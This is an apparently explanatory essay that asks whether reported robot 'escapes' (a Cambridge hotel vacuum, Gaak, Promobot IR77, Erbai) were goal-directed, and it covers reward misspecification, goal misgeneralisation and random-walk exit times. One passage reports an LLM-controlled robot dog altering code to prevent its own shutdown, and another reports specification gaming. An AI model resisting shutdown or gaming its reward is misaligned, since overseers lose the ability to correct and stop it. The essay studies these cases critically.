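# Robots that leave confinement, and what this shows about learned goals

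## What would it mean for a robot to try to escape?

On a Thursday in January 2022, a robot vacuum cleaner drove out of the front door of a Travelodge in Cambridge, England, and a hotel cleaner found it under a hedge the next day. The assistant manager wrote on social media that such machines normally sense the lip at the entrance and turn round, but this one "decided to make a run for it", according to BBC News' *Robot vacuum cleaner escapes from Cambridge Travelodge*.

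Strangers took up the theme, and *Robot vacuum cleaner escapes Cambridge hotel* (Tidman, 2022) collected replies such as "Be free, little one". Most of this was a joke, which the hotel chain, Travelodge, later used in a press release for its new fleet of robot cleaners. The release, Hospitality Net's *It's a UK First*, lists the Cambridge machine among the "casualties" of training, next to one from Gatwick Airport that supposedly turned up in Spain. But robots do sometimes turn up where their keepers did not want them, and some run on software that nobody wrote line by line, so it is a real question whether such a machine was trying to get out.

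Calling a robot's departure an "escape" assumes that the robot was trying to leave. A sleepwalker who wanders through an unlocked prison gate has left the prison, but few people would say that he was trying to escape. An *exit* is a robot's leaving the area where its keepers wanted it to stay, for whatever reason. An *escape* is an exit that the robot's control system was steering towards. The hedge where the Cambridge robot was found is good evidence of an exit. Evidence of an escape would have to come from the control system, and the news reports on that robot contain none. Government Technology's *How did a Roomba manage to escape a hotel?* mentions the more mundane possibility that the sensors missed the lip. Reports of two older cases also give evidence of an exit but not of an escape. When Gaak, a robot from an evolution experiment, left in 2002, The Independent called it a "bid for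 freedom". When Promobot IR77, a Russian robot, left its laboratory in 2016, Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* put the word "escaped" in quotation marks.

People also use words that imply intent when a robot stays still. In June 2026, a delivery robot in Arizona came upon an armed police operation and did not move when officers told it to. Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, wrote that the robot "refused to leave". Its owners said it had stopped and waited safely, as planned, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*. If people say a robot is refusing when it stays still and fleeing when it moves, we learn very little about the robot from those words.

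### The control loop

A mobile robot repeats a loop many times a second. Its sensors take readings, such as whether a bumper switch has hit a chair leg or how far the robot's underside is from the floor, measured by infrared. The *controller*, the rule that turns sensor readings into movements, uses the latest readings to set the speed of each motor. The robot moves a little, the readings change, and the loop starts again. A robot that leaves its enclosure does so through many of these steps, and none of them needs to involve a representation of "outside".

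Some controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand. A class exercise from Imperial College London lists the usual features of a robot floor cleaner: random movement, wall following, "cliff sensors" that detect a drop, and "virtual walls" that mark a boundary where no real wall stands. The students' task is to sketch the path of a robot that moves in a "random bounce" style, driving straight until it hits something, then turning and driving on. If such a robot leaves its area, an engineer can, at least in principle, trace the exit to particular lines of code and sensor readings.

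To evolve controllers by selection, an experimenter starts with a batch that have random settings, runs and scores each one, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* describes a similar experiment with physical machines, in which five wheeled "predators" and six "prey" competed at a science centre in Rotherham, England.

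A trained controller is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers a learning algorithm adjusts little by little. The algorithm may push the network to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations or to get a higher score. The second method is called *reinforcement learning*. Some trained controllers also take a goal as an input. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts a controller that follows an expert's demonstrations with a "goal-conditioned" one, which learns to reach whatever state the user specifies. An engineer can look up the goal a goal-conditioned robot was given, but most trained controllers take no goal as an input, so there is none to look up. Their makers chose a score and a training environment, and training produced a rule that the makers did not write and often cannot read.

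### Objective, reward and goal

In reinforcement learning the designer supplies a *reward function*, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$. $S$ is the set of possible situations, or states, $A$ is the set of possible actions, and $\mathbb{R}$ is the set of real numbers. The function takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and gives back a number, the *reward*. Researchers in this field call the controller a *policy* and write it $\pi$. Training searches for a policy with a high expected discounted reward:

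$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the overall score of the policy. The letter $t$ counts time steps, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the policy picks there, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The sum adds up the rewards of all steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a point now. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, since wheels slip and dirt falls in different places. (A real robot never has the whole of $s_t$ and must act on its sensor readings.)

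Training uses a reward formula to adjust the robot's controller, but afterwards the controller can usually run without anyone computing the reward. A cleaning robot in an office is therefore following a rule of a kind that earned many points during training, rather than collecting points as it works.

Loose talk of what a robot "wants" runs together the *intended objective*, which is what the designers wanted the robot to do, the reward, and the *learned goal*, the outcome that the trained controller in fact steers towards across changed circumstances. A formula from *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating the design of rewards, helps to pull them apart. With the paper's score function written out as a word, it reads:

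$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathrm{score}\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

$I$ is the instruction that expresses the intended behaviour, $E$ is the training environment, $L$ is the learning algorithm, and $L(E,R)$ is the policy that training produces with reward function $R$. The score measures how well this policy's behaviour matches the instruction, and the best reward function $R^{\star}$ is one that maximises this match. Designers never set the behaviour directly. They choose a reward and an environment and take the policy the algorithm returns, so things can go wrong in two places.

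One possible mismatch is between the instruction and the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. This is *reward misspecification*, in which the reward formula scores unwanted behaviour above the behaviour the designers wanted. It happens because designers find it hard to write down exactly what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore treats the reward that an agent optimises as only an approximation of the designer's preferences. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers have come to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

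The other gap is between the reward and the policy. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a simple video game in which only a coin gave any reward, and in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but the program had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that merely happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

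*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. It requires neither an inner representation of the goal nor a "desire" for it, and it accepts that several goals may fit the same behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead uses "internally-represented goals", meaning something inside the network that functions as a learned reward. The behavioural account is easier to apply to robots that leave confinement, provided that one takes the changed circumstances into account. A single trip through a door is consistent with a goal of leaving, a goal of covering as much floor as possible, or no goal at all.

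### Four explanations of one exit

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates various kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Suppose a similar robot works in one room with a door to a corridor. Its owners want the room to be clean and the robot to stay in it. One evening somebody leaves the door open, and in the morning the robot is in the corridor.

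**Undirected movement.** The robot can leave without its controller steering it towards the corridor. It may bounce around at random until one of its straight runs passes through the gap, or the sensor that should turn it back at the threshold may fail. A trained controller can also go wrong in this way if it acts incompetently in conditions that were absent from its training. Researchers call this *capability misgeneralisation*, to distinguish it from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

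**A reward that favours leaving.** Suppose that the designers gave one point per gram of dust but didn't specify that the dust must come from the room. The room is nearly clean and yields one gram a minute. The corridor yields three, but the robot must drive for five minutes to reach it and collects nothing on the way. With one step per minute and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ points, and leaving is worth $0.9^5 \times 3/(1-0.9)$, or about 17.7. Training that works properly will favour a controller that leaves. At $\gamma = 0.7$, which discounts later rewards more heavily, staying is worth about 3.3 points and leaving about 1.7, so the same reward would favour a controller that stays.

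**A learned goal of leaving.** Suppose the designers repair the reward function so that only dust from the room counts and the robot loses points for crossing the threshold. In the training rooms, the door is always shut and most of the grit lies just inside it, where people's shoes have dropped it. A controller that finds the door and keeps pushing against it will score very well there, and the penalty never applies because no robot can cross. In the office, where the door is open, the same controller steers neatly round the furniture, reaches the doorway and keeps going. The designers never rewarded leaving, and the reward function would have penalised it. Shah and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralisation only if the robot were still capable of cleaning the room in its new surroundings.

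**Leaving as a means to a task.** Many robot vacuums drive back to a docking station when the battery runs low (Ingenia, *Robotic vacuum cleaners*, 2022). If the dock is in the corridor, a robot that plans ahead may leave the room to recharge so that it can continue the cleaning its owners assigned. Leaving is then an *instrumental goal*, something that a system pursues because it helps to achieve something else. If the owners move the dock into the room, the robot no longer has this reason to leave.

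More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A flawed reward explains why training produced a certain controller, but not what that controller steers towards. The robot with the carelessly written dust formula may have learned to seek out the doorway, or it may have learned only to drive in long straight lines, which took it into the corridor often enough to raise its score. The first would be an escape and the second an exit, although the same reward could produce either. A robot that has learned the goal of leaving escapes in the plainest sense. So does one that leaves as a means to a task, though its final goal is a clean room rather than freedom. Since all four explanations can produce the same path, an investigator has to change something, such as the location of the dirt or the dock, and see whether the path changes too.

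### Confinement and shutdown

Confinement limits where a robot can be, while shutdown stops it from running. A robot that resisted confinement would have to get past doors, barriers or the people who mind them. *Shutdown resistance* is action by a system that prevents or delays its shutdown, which a robot can do without moving.

Leaving confinement and resisting shutdown can occur separately. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog controlled by a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots. The researchers told it to patrol a room containing a red button that would shut it down. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by altering the relevant code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Nothing in the task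 called for leaving the room. The Cambridge vacuum cleaner did leave, but nobody reported that it did anything about its off switch.

A robot can be hard to switch off without resisting anyone, just as it can end up in a corridor without having tried to get there. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot reportedly lost the link to its remote controller and thrashed about on the floor while staff struggled to switch it off. People online said that it had "gone wild", but Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction.

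When a robot gets past a door or an off switch, one has to ask whether the system was steering towards that result and, if so, for what purpose. A locked door and an off switch can both stop a robot from cleaning, so a controller that steers towards a clean floor could have the same kind of reason to get round either. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports evidence for this type of explanation from a test in which language models had to solve maths problems and did not control a robot. The researchers concluded that when the models resisted shutdown, they were trying to finish what they took to be their main task. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs. The researchers did not rule out self-preservation as a motive, but they did not need a "survival drive" to explain what they saw.

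## What happened in the reported robot escapes?

According to news reports, two robots with supposedly learned behaviour got out of the places where they were meant to stay. Gaak left an English science centre in 2002, and Promobot IR77 turned up on a Russian street in 2016. A third robot, Erbai, became famous in 2024 for leading a dozen others towards the door of a Shanghai showroom. Nearly everything known about the three comes from people who had an exhibit or a product to show the public. The stories may still be true, but the reliability of each detail depends on who saw it.

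### Gaak

Gaak belonged to Living Robots, an exhibit at the Magna science centre in Rotherham. Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, led the £500,000 project. His team spent 18 months preparing it, and visitors could watch the robots in half-hour shows from a 500-seat auditorium starting on 27 March 2002, The Independent reported at the time.

The predator and prey robots in the arena all needed energy, which was also the measure of their success. The prey got it by parking under bright white lights that charged their solar panels. The predators had metal fangs instead of solar panels, and had to catch a prey robot and drain its battery. Infrared sensors let each robot tell predators from prey, and a simple neural network turned the sensor readings into movements. The newspaper described the robots' "genes" as the settings that determined where, when and how quickly they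 moved.

For two years, the team planned to periodically pick the two robots with the most energy and copy half the genes of each into a third robot, which would replace the weakest. Each new robot would therefore start with a mixture of two controllers that had done well. Sharkey hoped the predators would eventually hunt in packs, though he expected them to fight one another over the prey at first.

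Laboratory work had shown that selection of this kind can produce skilful movement. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada evolved neural networks for two miniature robots, a predator with a vision system and a faster prey with proximity sensors. Within a few generations, the robots developed various efficient ways of chasing and escaping. But "escaping" in such experiments means that the prey gets away from a predator inside the arena, whereas Gaak was a predator.

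On Wednesday 19 June 2002, Gaak was out of the arena for minor repairs, according to a report from The Age that Granneman copied in *Robot on the run*. Higgens (2002) gave the main account the next day in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*. Sharkey left Gaak in a small makeshift paddock and returned 15 minutes later to find it gone. He later concluded that it had gone down an access slope and out through the front door. Dan Lowthorpe, a visitor, nearly drove over it at the main entrance to the car park.

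Lowthorpe is a useful witness because he was visiting the exhibit and had no apparent part in running it. He described only the end of the robot's journey. Nobody claimed to have watched the start, and accounts of it differ. Higgens wrote that the robot had "forced its way out" of the paddock. According to *Businesses set to determine college courses*, Times Higher Education's digest of that day's newspapers, it crept along a barrier until it found a gap. The difference matters because a robot can push through a flimsy fence just by driving forwards, while following a barrier requires at least a rule for staying close to walls. Both versions must be reconstructions, as Sharkey had his back turned. Times Higher Education reported that Sharkey thought the robot had been cunning and expected to need a while to explain its exit, which suggests that he credited the robot with cleverness before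 he knew how it had got out.

Sharkey also told reporters that the robots had "learnt a significant amount" since March and were becoming more intelligent by the day. According to the description from March, however, learning took place when the team replaced one robot's settings with a mixture of two others'. Gaak got out only 12 weeks after the opening, and the reports do not say how many rounds of copying the team had completed or how many had affected Gaak. The scoring also gave no reason to leave, because a predator got its energy from prey and there were no prey in the car park. As long as the arena stayed shut, no robot could have earned a higher score by leaving. Gaak may have carried some habit from the arena into the paddock, such as moving about until it met something, but this is a guess, because the reports do not describe its controller in any detail.

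Gaak also escaped only once, and nobody was watching, so the cause may have been as simple as a badly fastened fence. If Sharkey had put Gaak back in the paddock twenty times and it had left by the same gap eighteen times, there would be a pattern to explain. He might then have moved the gap to see whether Gaak still found it.

The story still grew as it was retold. In the press digest, the visitor found Gaak "before it reached the M1", although no account from 2002 describes the robot approaching that motorway. In *Escape of the Gaak*, a later University of Oxford blog post on new technologies and the ethics of war, the robot finds a gap in the barrier and continues "across a car park to the M1 motorway". The post also includes the motorist, so readers picture the near-collision on the motorway instead of at the car park gate. It concludes that learning machines are unpredictable. Gaak's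 exit surprised its keepers, but a machine that cannot learn, such as a remote-controlled toy left switched on, might have surprised them too.

Magna also lost a robotic airship about 13 feet long, according to a news report copied into the forum thread *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway*. A gust carried it away while two technicians were moving it, and staff had to warn the airports at Manchester and Sheffield. The headline was "Robot balloon escapes". The airship had a computer for avoiding obstacles, but it cannot have planned to leave, since the wind moved it.

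None of the reports from 2002 contains an accusation that anyone staged Gaak's exit. The centre was a new attraction that charged adults £6.99, according to the NZ Herald, so it stood to gain from the publicity. That gave it a motive to stage the exit, but isn't evidence that it did.

### Promobot IR77

Promobot, a company in Perm, Russia, makes robots that answer questions and advertise products in public places. IR77 was a prototype of the company's third model. It was shaped like a snowman, with an electronic face and a large screen on its chest.

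The company published its account in a blog post the day after the exit. Its engineers were testing a new positioning system, meant to let the robot move by itself without collisions, when somebody left a gate open. The robot rolled about 50 metres to a street, lost power and blocked a lane of traffic for about 40 minutes. Global News' *Runaway Russian robot may be scrapped* (2016) dates the exit to 14 June. The company's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, told the Russian news site ura.ru that an engineer had driven onto the testing ground and forgotten to close the gates, according to a translation by Manufacturing Business Technology. In Digital Trends' *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*, he described "a small traffic jam" and said one person had called the police.

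The reports disagree on some trivial details. One gives the distance as 45 metres and most give 50, and the wait in the road lasts either 40 or 45 minutes. They disagree more seriously about where the robot started. Kivokurtsev described a testing ground with gates wide enough to drive through. According to the retelling of the company's post in BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt*, the robot left through the offices on a Wednesday, although 14 June was a Tuesday. Enterprise's *Robot escapes from Russian lab, did not take over the world* (2016) quotes another version from The Washington Post, in which IR77 was in a room with orders to move about freely for an hour and then return to a set spot. Early in the test, it went through an open door, and a programmer caught it and brought it back.

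Unlike other outlets, Enterprise reports that the episode in the room happened minutes before the one in the street. But if the description of the test is right, the exit is much less mysterious, because a robot told to roam could go through an open door without wanting to leave.

The number of articles makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because articles that copy the same press release are not independent sources. BBC's *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam* relied on the local edition of the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty and a video posted online. Chris Mills, who wrote the BGR article, traced the English-language coverage to the company's own post and to Central European News, an agency that critics had accused of supplying false stories. Atlas Obscura's *Is the Internet's Favorite Robot a Fraud?* (2016) identifies the same two sources, and its writer admits that she had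 repeated the story without hedging.

### The claim that the robot kept trying

IR77 stood out because of the claim that it kept trying to leave after its makers had changed its software. A single escape through an open gate would have made it little more than a curiosity.

About a week after the first exit, British and American outlets reported a second attempt. Live Science took the story from the tabloid The Mirror, which reported Kivokurtsev as saying that the robot might have to be scrapped. Global News also reported him as saying that the company had "changed the AI system twice" and that other robots of the same make were not trying to escape. New East Digital Archive's *This freedom-loving robot keeps trying to escape a Russian lab* (2016) quotes a more technical-sounding version that he gave to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in which the company had "cross-flashed the memory"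 of IR77 twice and the robot still moved persistently towards the exit.

If all of this were true, it would deserve a proper investigation, because a tendency that survives two rewrites in one robot and doesn't appear in the others is at least regular. But Kivokurtsev left out nearly everything needed to interpret it. Changing "the AI system" may not be the same operation as rewriting "the memory". A robot may store its control program, its map of the surroundings and its sensor settings separately, so engineers could replace one of these and leave an old route stored in another. A mechanical fault could also survive the rewrites. If one of IR77's wheels had dragged slightly, the robot would have drifted in the same direction after every rewrite, unlike the other robots with sound wheels.

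The comparison with the sister robots is weaker still because Kivokurtsev did not say how many robots he meant, whether they ran the same software, or whether anyone had tested them in the same place with the same door open. Suppose that ten identical robots each spend a week moving at random in a room with one exit. One will come near the exit more often than the others, and an engineer who notices this afterwards may well conclude that it wants to get out. To rule out chance, Kivokurtsev would have to pick the robot first and then count its later trips, including those that lead away from the door.

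The reports of the second attempt don't give a route or distance, or cite any witness from outside the company. The only detailed account is the one about the room, the open door and the programmer, and it is unclear where that fits in the order of events. The dates are also inconsistent. The New East Digital Archive article of 15 July says the first exit happened "earlier this month", but it had happened a month before.

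The company itself interpreted the exit in different ways. Its blog post called it a successful test of the navigation system, since the robot had hurt nobody and was undamaged. Its co-founder described the same behaviour to The Mirror as a defect for which the robot might be scrapped. Live Science noted that the company's English-language website listed, as one of a Promobot's advantages over a human promoter, that it "will not be confused and stray".

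### Was it a publicity stunt?

Mills made the fullest case that Promobot staged the June exit. Readers can easily check several of his points against what the company's founder, Aleksei Iuzhakov, later told Atlas Obscura.

The most obvious oddity is that the robot's face and chest screen are lit in the pictures from the street, although the company said the battery had died. Iuzhakov replied that separate batteries power the display and the motor. That would fully explain the pictures, and anyone with a Promobot could check it by opening the robot up.

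Mills also doubted that the robot could have made the journey. Earlier videos showed it moving over very smooth ground at about one mile an hour, while Google Street View images of the alley showed kerbs of an inch or two (roughly 2.5 to 5 centimetres). Iuzhakov said that the robot can manage kerbs of up to four centimetres. By that figure, it could manage the lower kerbs in this range but not the highest. Nobody seems to have measured the kerbs themselves.

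The robot's slow speed, on the other hand, makes the company's account more plausible. Mills found it hard to believe that nobody noticed a robot moving so slowly, but at one mile an hour it would cover 50 metres in just under two minutes, and a robot is easier to miss for two minutes than for 40. Business Insider's *A robot fled its testing site* (2016) asked how the company could have failed to notice for 40 minutes that its machine was gone. This seems the better question, because by the company's own account the prototype was standing 50 metres away in the middle of a road, with a crowd and the police around it.

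Digital photographs normally carry hidden data about when they were taken and with what camera. Mills found that this data was missing from the pictures of the exit but present in pictures from earlier posts on the same blog. Iuzhakov said that the data had disappeared during uploading, which may be true but doesn't explain why the earlier pictures kept theirs. The video was on the company's own YouTube account, and Mills could find no copy from the person who had supposedly filmed it. Manufacturing Business Technology reported that Russian television broadcast footage of the scene, but the channel's own crew may not have been there.

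Some of the suspicions are weak. Mills thought that traffic police would have pushed the robot to the kerb instead of closing the lane, but he admitted that he had little experience of Russian traffic police. Business Insider found it hard to believe that an engineer would leave a gate open in front of an expensive machine, but people sometimes leave gates open even when the consequences could be serious.

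The timing of the escape looks suspicious. A week earlier, Promobot had announced that it would present its new model in the autumn. According to Business Insider, the company's blog post about the runaway robot opened with a reminder of those presentations and ended by mentioning a possible appearance at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. Russian media were the first to call the escape a ploy. But with a product to launch, Promobot would have been just as eager to publicize a real accident, so the promotion shows that it wanted attention but doesn't establish whether the escape was staged.

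The company's conduct afterwards is somewhat more telling. Atlas Obscura lists what journalists received over the following weeks. The day after the threat to scrap the robot, they got an email about dozens of letters from around the world begging the company to spare "the robot with a character". In July, a Promobot was supposedly learning to play Pokémon Go, though the video doesn't show it catching anything. An August clip showed a robot interrupting people who were watching the opening of the Olympic Games to give a speech on human vanity. Iuzhakov said that the company had loaded IR77 with the Bible and the works of philosophers who wrote on freedom, and that its new neural network had made its own speech out of them. By October, the company was claiming that police had tried to handcuff one of its robots in a crowded place. REINS's *Robot arrested in Russia?* (2016), a post on a research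 project's blog, used that story as an example of people's tendency to credit robots with far too much.

With this many remarkable incidents in five months, Promobot probably staged some of them, which makes it more likely that it staged the first. The Olympic clip is also relevant to whether IR77 had a learned controller at all. Mills pointed out that Promobot had not claimed any deep machine-learning ability before it suddenly displayed one that large technology companies were spending fortunes on. Kivokurtsev's remark that the robot was "learning automatic movement algorithms" may refer to actual machine learning, or it may be sales language for engineers adjusting the software.

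Iuzhakov denied everything, writing "We do not stage any incidents in the lab," and said the publicity had stunned the company. Mills conceded that he had no proof. I am fairly confident that a Promobot stood in a street in Perm in June 2016 and that people filmed it there. There is no proof that it drove there by itself or that its battery went flat. I think staging is at least as likely as an accident.

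Settling the dispute about that day would reveal little about the robot's goals. If the company pushed the robot into the road, the incident provides no information about the controller. If the company told the whole truth, a robot that was practising moving about went through a gate that a person had left open, which shows only that it left. Only the later claim that the robot persisted could suggest an escape, and Kivokurtsev is the only source for that claim. A robot whose positioning system is being tested has to estimate its own position continually, so a file of those estimates from a few runs would have given outsiders more information than all the photographs, but the coverage contains no sign that the company offered one.

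### Erbai

The third case began with a video that looked like night-time surveillance footage. The footage dates from 26 August 2024, according to the Deccan Herald. It was released that autumn and drew more than 30 million views on the Chinese video platform Douyin. In the video, a small white robot approaches some larger ones parked along a wall in a dark exhibition hall and asks one whether it is working overtime. The larger robot answers that it never gets off work and has no home. The small robot invites it to come along, and the machines follow it towards the exit one after another.

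In The Star's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* (2024), the people behind the small robot, Erbai, explain how they arranged this. Its developer, Mao Feifei of the start-up Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, said he had programmed the robots to recognise "home" as the exit of the hall and to head there on the command "go home". A colleague, Hai Wei, said the developer had then asked Erbai to bring the others "home". She said the conversation was unrehearsed and came from generative AI, presumably a language model.

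King of Computer Media's *China's AI robot "Er Bai" actually led a great escape* (2024) has further details from the video's creator. She had given Erbai its order as a test. She worked with a robotics company in Shanghai, and Erbai was allowed to obtain the operating protocols and permissions of the company's robots. The robots never got out of the building because the exhibition centre's main door was not connected to the network.

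On this account, the robots in the most famous mass escape never got out. They left their places along the wall and reached a door that none of them could open. This is also the only one of the three cases with good evidence that a control system was steering towards the way out, because Mao, the developer, has said that it was told to. Mao has also explained what the word "home" meant for the robots, so nobody needs to infer a hidden goal from their path. The learned part of the system seems to have produced the robots' talk, while Mao chose the destination.

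News outlets muddled these facts. Gulf News' *Caught on video* wrongly named Unitree, another Hangzhou robot maker, as Erbai's manufacturer and said the larger robots actually left the showroom. It described the scene as an experiment that the Shanghai company had agreed to but that was "not scripted or staged". In the Deccan Herald, Erbai's maker said the whole scene was staged as a test, though nobody had expected the other robots to obey.

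These descriptions conflict less than they appear to. If a language model produced the exact wording of the conversation, nobody had scripted those words, but people had still chosen the order, the command, the meaning of "home" and the robots that would hear it. The more important disagreement is about access. Both newspapers report the Shanghai company as saying that Erbai had managed to get into its robots' operating protocols, which sounds like a break-in. The creator said the two sides had agreed on that access. This fits better with Mao's explanation, since somebody had to teach the larger robots where "home" was before the night of the video. Erbai's listed functions include remote control, so it is unclear how much of its own movement was autonomous. Like Promobot, the start-up had a product to sell, and it hoped to begin mass production by August 2025 at about 5,000 yuan (690 US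 dollars) a robot.

The Perm and Shanghai videos at least showed real robots, but a similar clip today may not. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact check from September, examined a series of viral videos of runaway medical robots and found that many were AI-generated and showed no real people or events. Mills could argue from a lit screen and the height of a kerb because a camera had filmed a real robot in a street. That reasoning doesn't work on a generated clip, so named witnesses and the robot's own records matter more.

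In the table, IR77 has two rows, because footage exists of its first exit and the later attempts rest on the company's word.

| Case | Source | Repeated? | Learned controller? | Published logs? | Evidence of staging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaak, Rotherham, 19 June 2002 | Noel Sharkey for the departure, a visiting motorist for the place where it ended up | No, a single event | Yes, a neural network bred by copying from the highest scorers | None reported | None reported, though the exhibit gained publicity |
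| Promobot IR77, first exit, Perm, 14 June 2016 | The company, plus footage of the robot in the street | The company says so (next row) | Unclear: the company spoke of "learning" without explaining it | None reported | Circumstantial evidence, which the company disputes |
| Promobot IR77, later attempts, 2016 | Almost entirely the company's co-founder | He says so, but gives no count of trials | Unclear, and he did not say what the two rewrites changed | None reported | The same doubts about the company, and no independent witness |
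| Erbai, Shanghai, 26 August 2024 | The start-up and its Shanghai partner, plus a surveillance clip | No, one filmed experiment | For the conversation, yes; the developer programmed the destination | None reported | The makers say that they arranged the test but did not rehearse the dialogue |

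## How can a robot get out without trying to?

Nobody published logs from Gaak or IR77, so the simplest explanation can't be ruled out for either robot, which is that it was moving about and came to a gap. Even a very simple controller can get a robot through a gap. Some of the clearest examples are machines from the 1940s and 1960s that had no computer on board, because people know exactly how they were wired.

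### Random roaming

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a round pen with a radius of 3 metres and a 1-metre gap in its fence. It repeatedly drives a short way and turns to face a random direction. Whenever it hits the fence, it turns back. Eventually, it will drive through the gap.

Mathematicians call the question of how long this takes the *narrow escape problem*. It comes mostly from biology, where the wanderer is a molecule on the surface of a cell. They model its path as Brownian motion, the jittery movement of a particle that keeps changing direction. Singer, Schuss and Holcman (2006), in *Narrow Escape, Part II*, derived the average time that such a particle needs to leave a disc if it starts at the centre:

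$$E[\tau] \approx \frac{R^2}{D}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 2 + \frac{1}{4}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the exit time, $E[\tau]$ is its average and $R$ is the radius of the disc. The diffusion coefficient $D$ measures how fast the particle spreads out: in open space, the square of its distance from the start grows on average by $4D$ every second. The angle $\varepsilon$, in radians, is half the angle that the gap takes up as seen from the centre. (The paper's introduction defines $\varepsilon$ as the gap's share of the whole boundary, but the derivation uses the half-angle, and the formula is correct only for that.)

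Suppose the robot drives at 0.3 metres per second and picks a new random direction after every metre. The square of its distance from the start then grows by an average of 1 square metre per run, or 0.3 square metres per second, so $D$ is 0.075 m²/s. A gap of 1 metre at a distance of 3 metres spans a third of a radian, so $\varepsilon = 1/6$. The fraction $R^2/D$ is 120 seconds, and the bracket is 1.79 + 0.69 + 0.25, or about 2.73. The average exit time is 328 seconds, about five and a half minutes.

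This estimate treats the robot as a point that never gets stuck or stops, in a perfectly round pen. The robot's size matters little, because the centre of a robot 35 centimetres wide has a narrower gap to pass through but also a smaller disc to wander in, and the two corrections almost cancel. The length of its runs matters more. The formula holds for a path made of tiny steps, which covers the area near the gap thoroughly. A robot with runs as long as the gap is wide will often drive past it, so it would take longer than five and a half minutes.

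Many robot vacuums drive in long straight runs and bounce off obstacles in random directions, so they need a different calculation. If such a robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the pen and to face in any direction, its chance of crossing the gap in a given second is $vw/(\pi A)$, where $v$ is its speed, $w$ is the width of the gap and $A$ is the area of the floor. At 0.3 metres per second, the chance is about 1 in 296, so the average wait is again about five minutes.

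Narrowing the gap delays the robot's exit surprisingly little. In the formula by Singer and his co-authors, halving the gap to 50 centimetres adds only 83 seconds to the average exit time, because that time depends on the logarithm of the gap's width. Doubling the radius of the pen while leaving the gap at 1 metre raises the average to about 27 minutes. The starting point also makes little difference. A robot that starts at the fence directly opposite the gap takes 53 seconds longer on average than one that starts in the middle.

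Individual exit times vary a great deal around these averages. *A spectral approach to the narrow escape problem in the disk* (2024) treats the exit time as a random variable, and describes a particle that stays trapped for a very long time before it leaves through one of the small openings. When the gap is narrow, the distribution of exit times is close to exponential, so the robot's chance of leaving in the next minute is about the same however long it has already been wandering. With an average of 328 seconds, half of all robots would be out in just under four minutes. About 6 per cent would still be inside after 15 minutes, which is how long Sharkey left Gaak alone.

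When a robot's wait to escape is exponential, it is no more likely to get out in the next minute after ten minutes of trapped driving than after one. Someone who watches it bump into a fence for ten minutes and then drive out may wrongly think that it has worked out where the gap is.

A robot can also get out when its confinement depends on a sensor and the sensor fails. If the Cambridge vacuum cleaner failed to detect the lip at the entrance even once, it would have continued outside instead of stopping at the door. Travelodge (2022) blamed a "technical glitch" but did not explain it. The machine was cleaning the reception area at the time, which suggests that it was close to the front door. Published details of ordinary robot vacuums do not help much, because sources disagree about the model. Government Technology called it a Roomba, whereas Travelodge said it had developed its own model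 with a Sheffield manufacturer.

Where the robot ended up fits undirected movement fairly well. It turned up in a hedge, apparently beside the hotel's front drive. According to Tidman, the assistant manager took 15 minutes to notice that it had gone, and in that time a robot driving at 0.3 metres per second would cover 270 metres. A robot steering away from the hotel could have got further, although it too might have got stuck in a hedge.

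### Following a wall

A robot that follows walls doesn't need luck to find a gap. Suppose its rule is to keep the fence close on its right by turning slightly left when the fence is too near and right when it is too far away. At a gap, the robot no longer senses the fence beside it, so it turns right until it does. By then it has gone round the end of the fence and is following the outside, still using the same rule.

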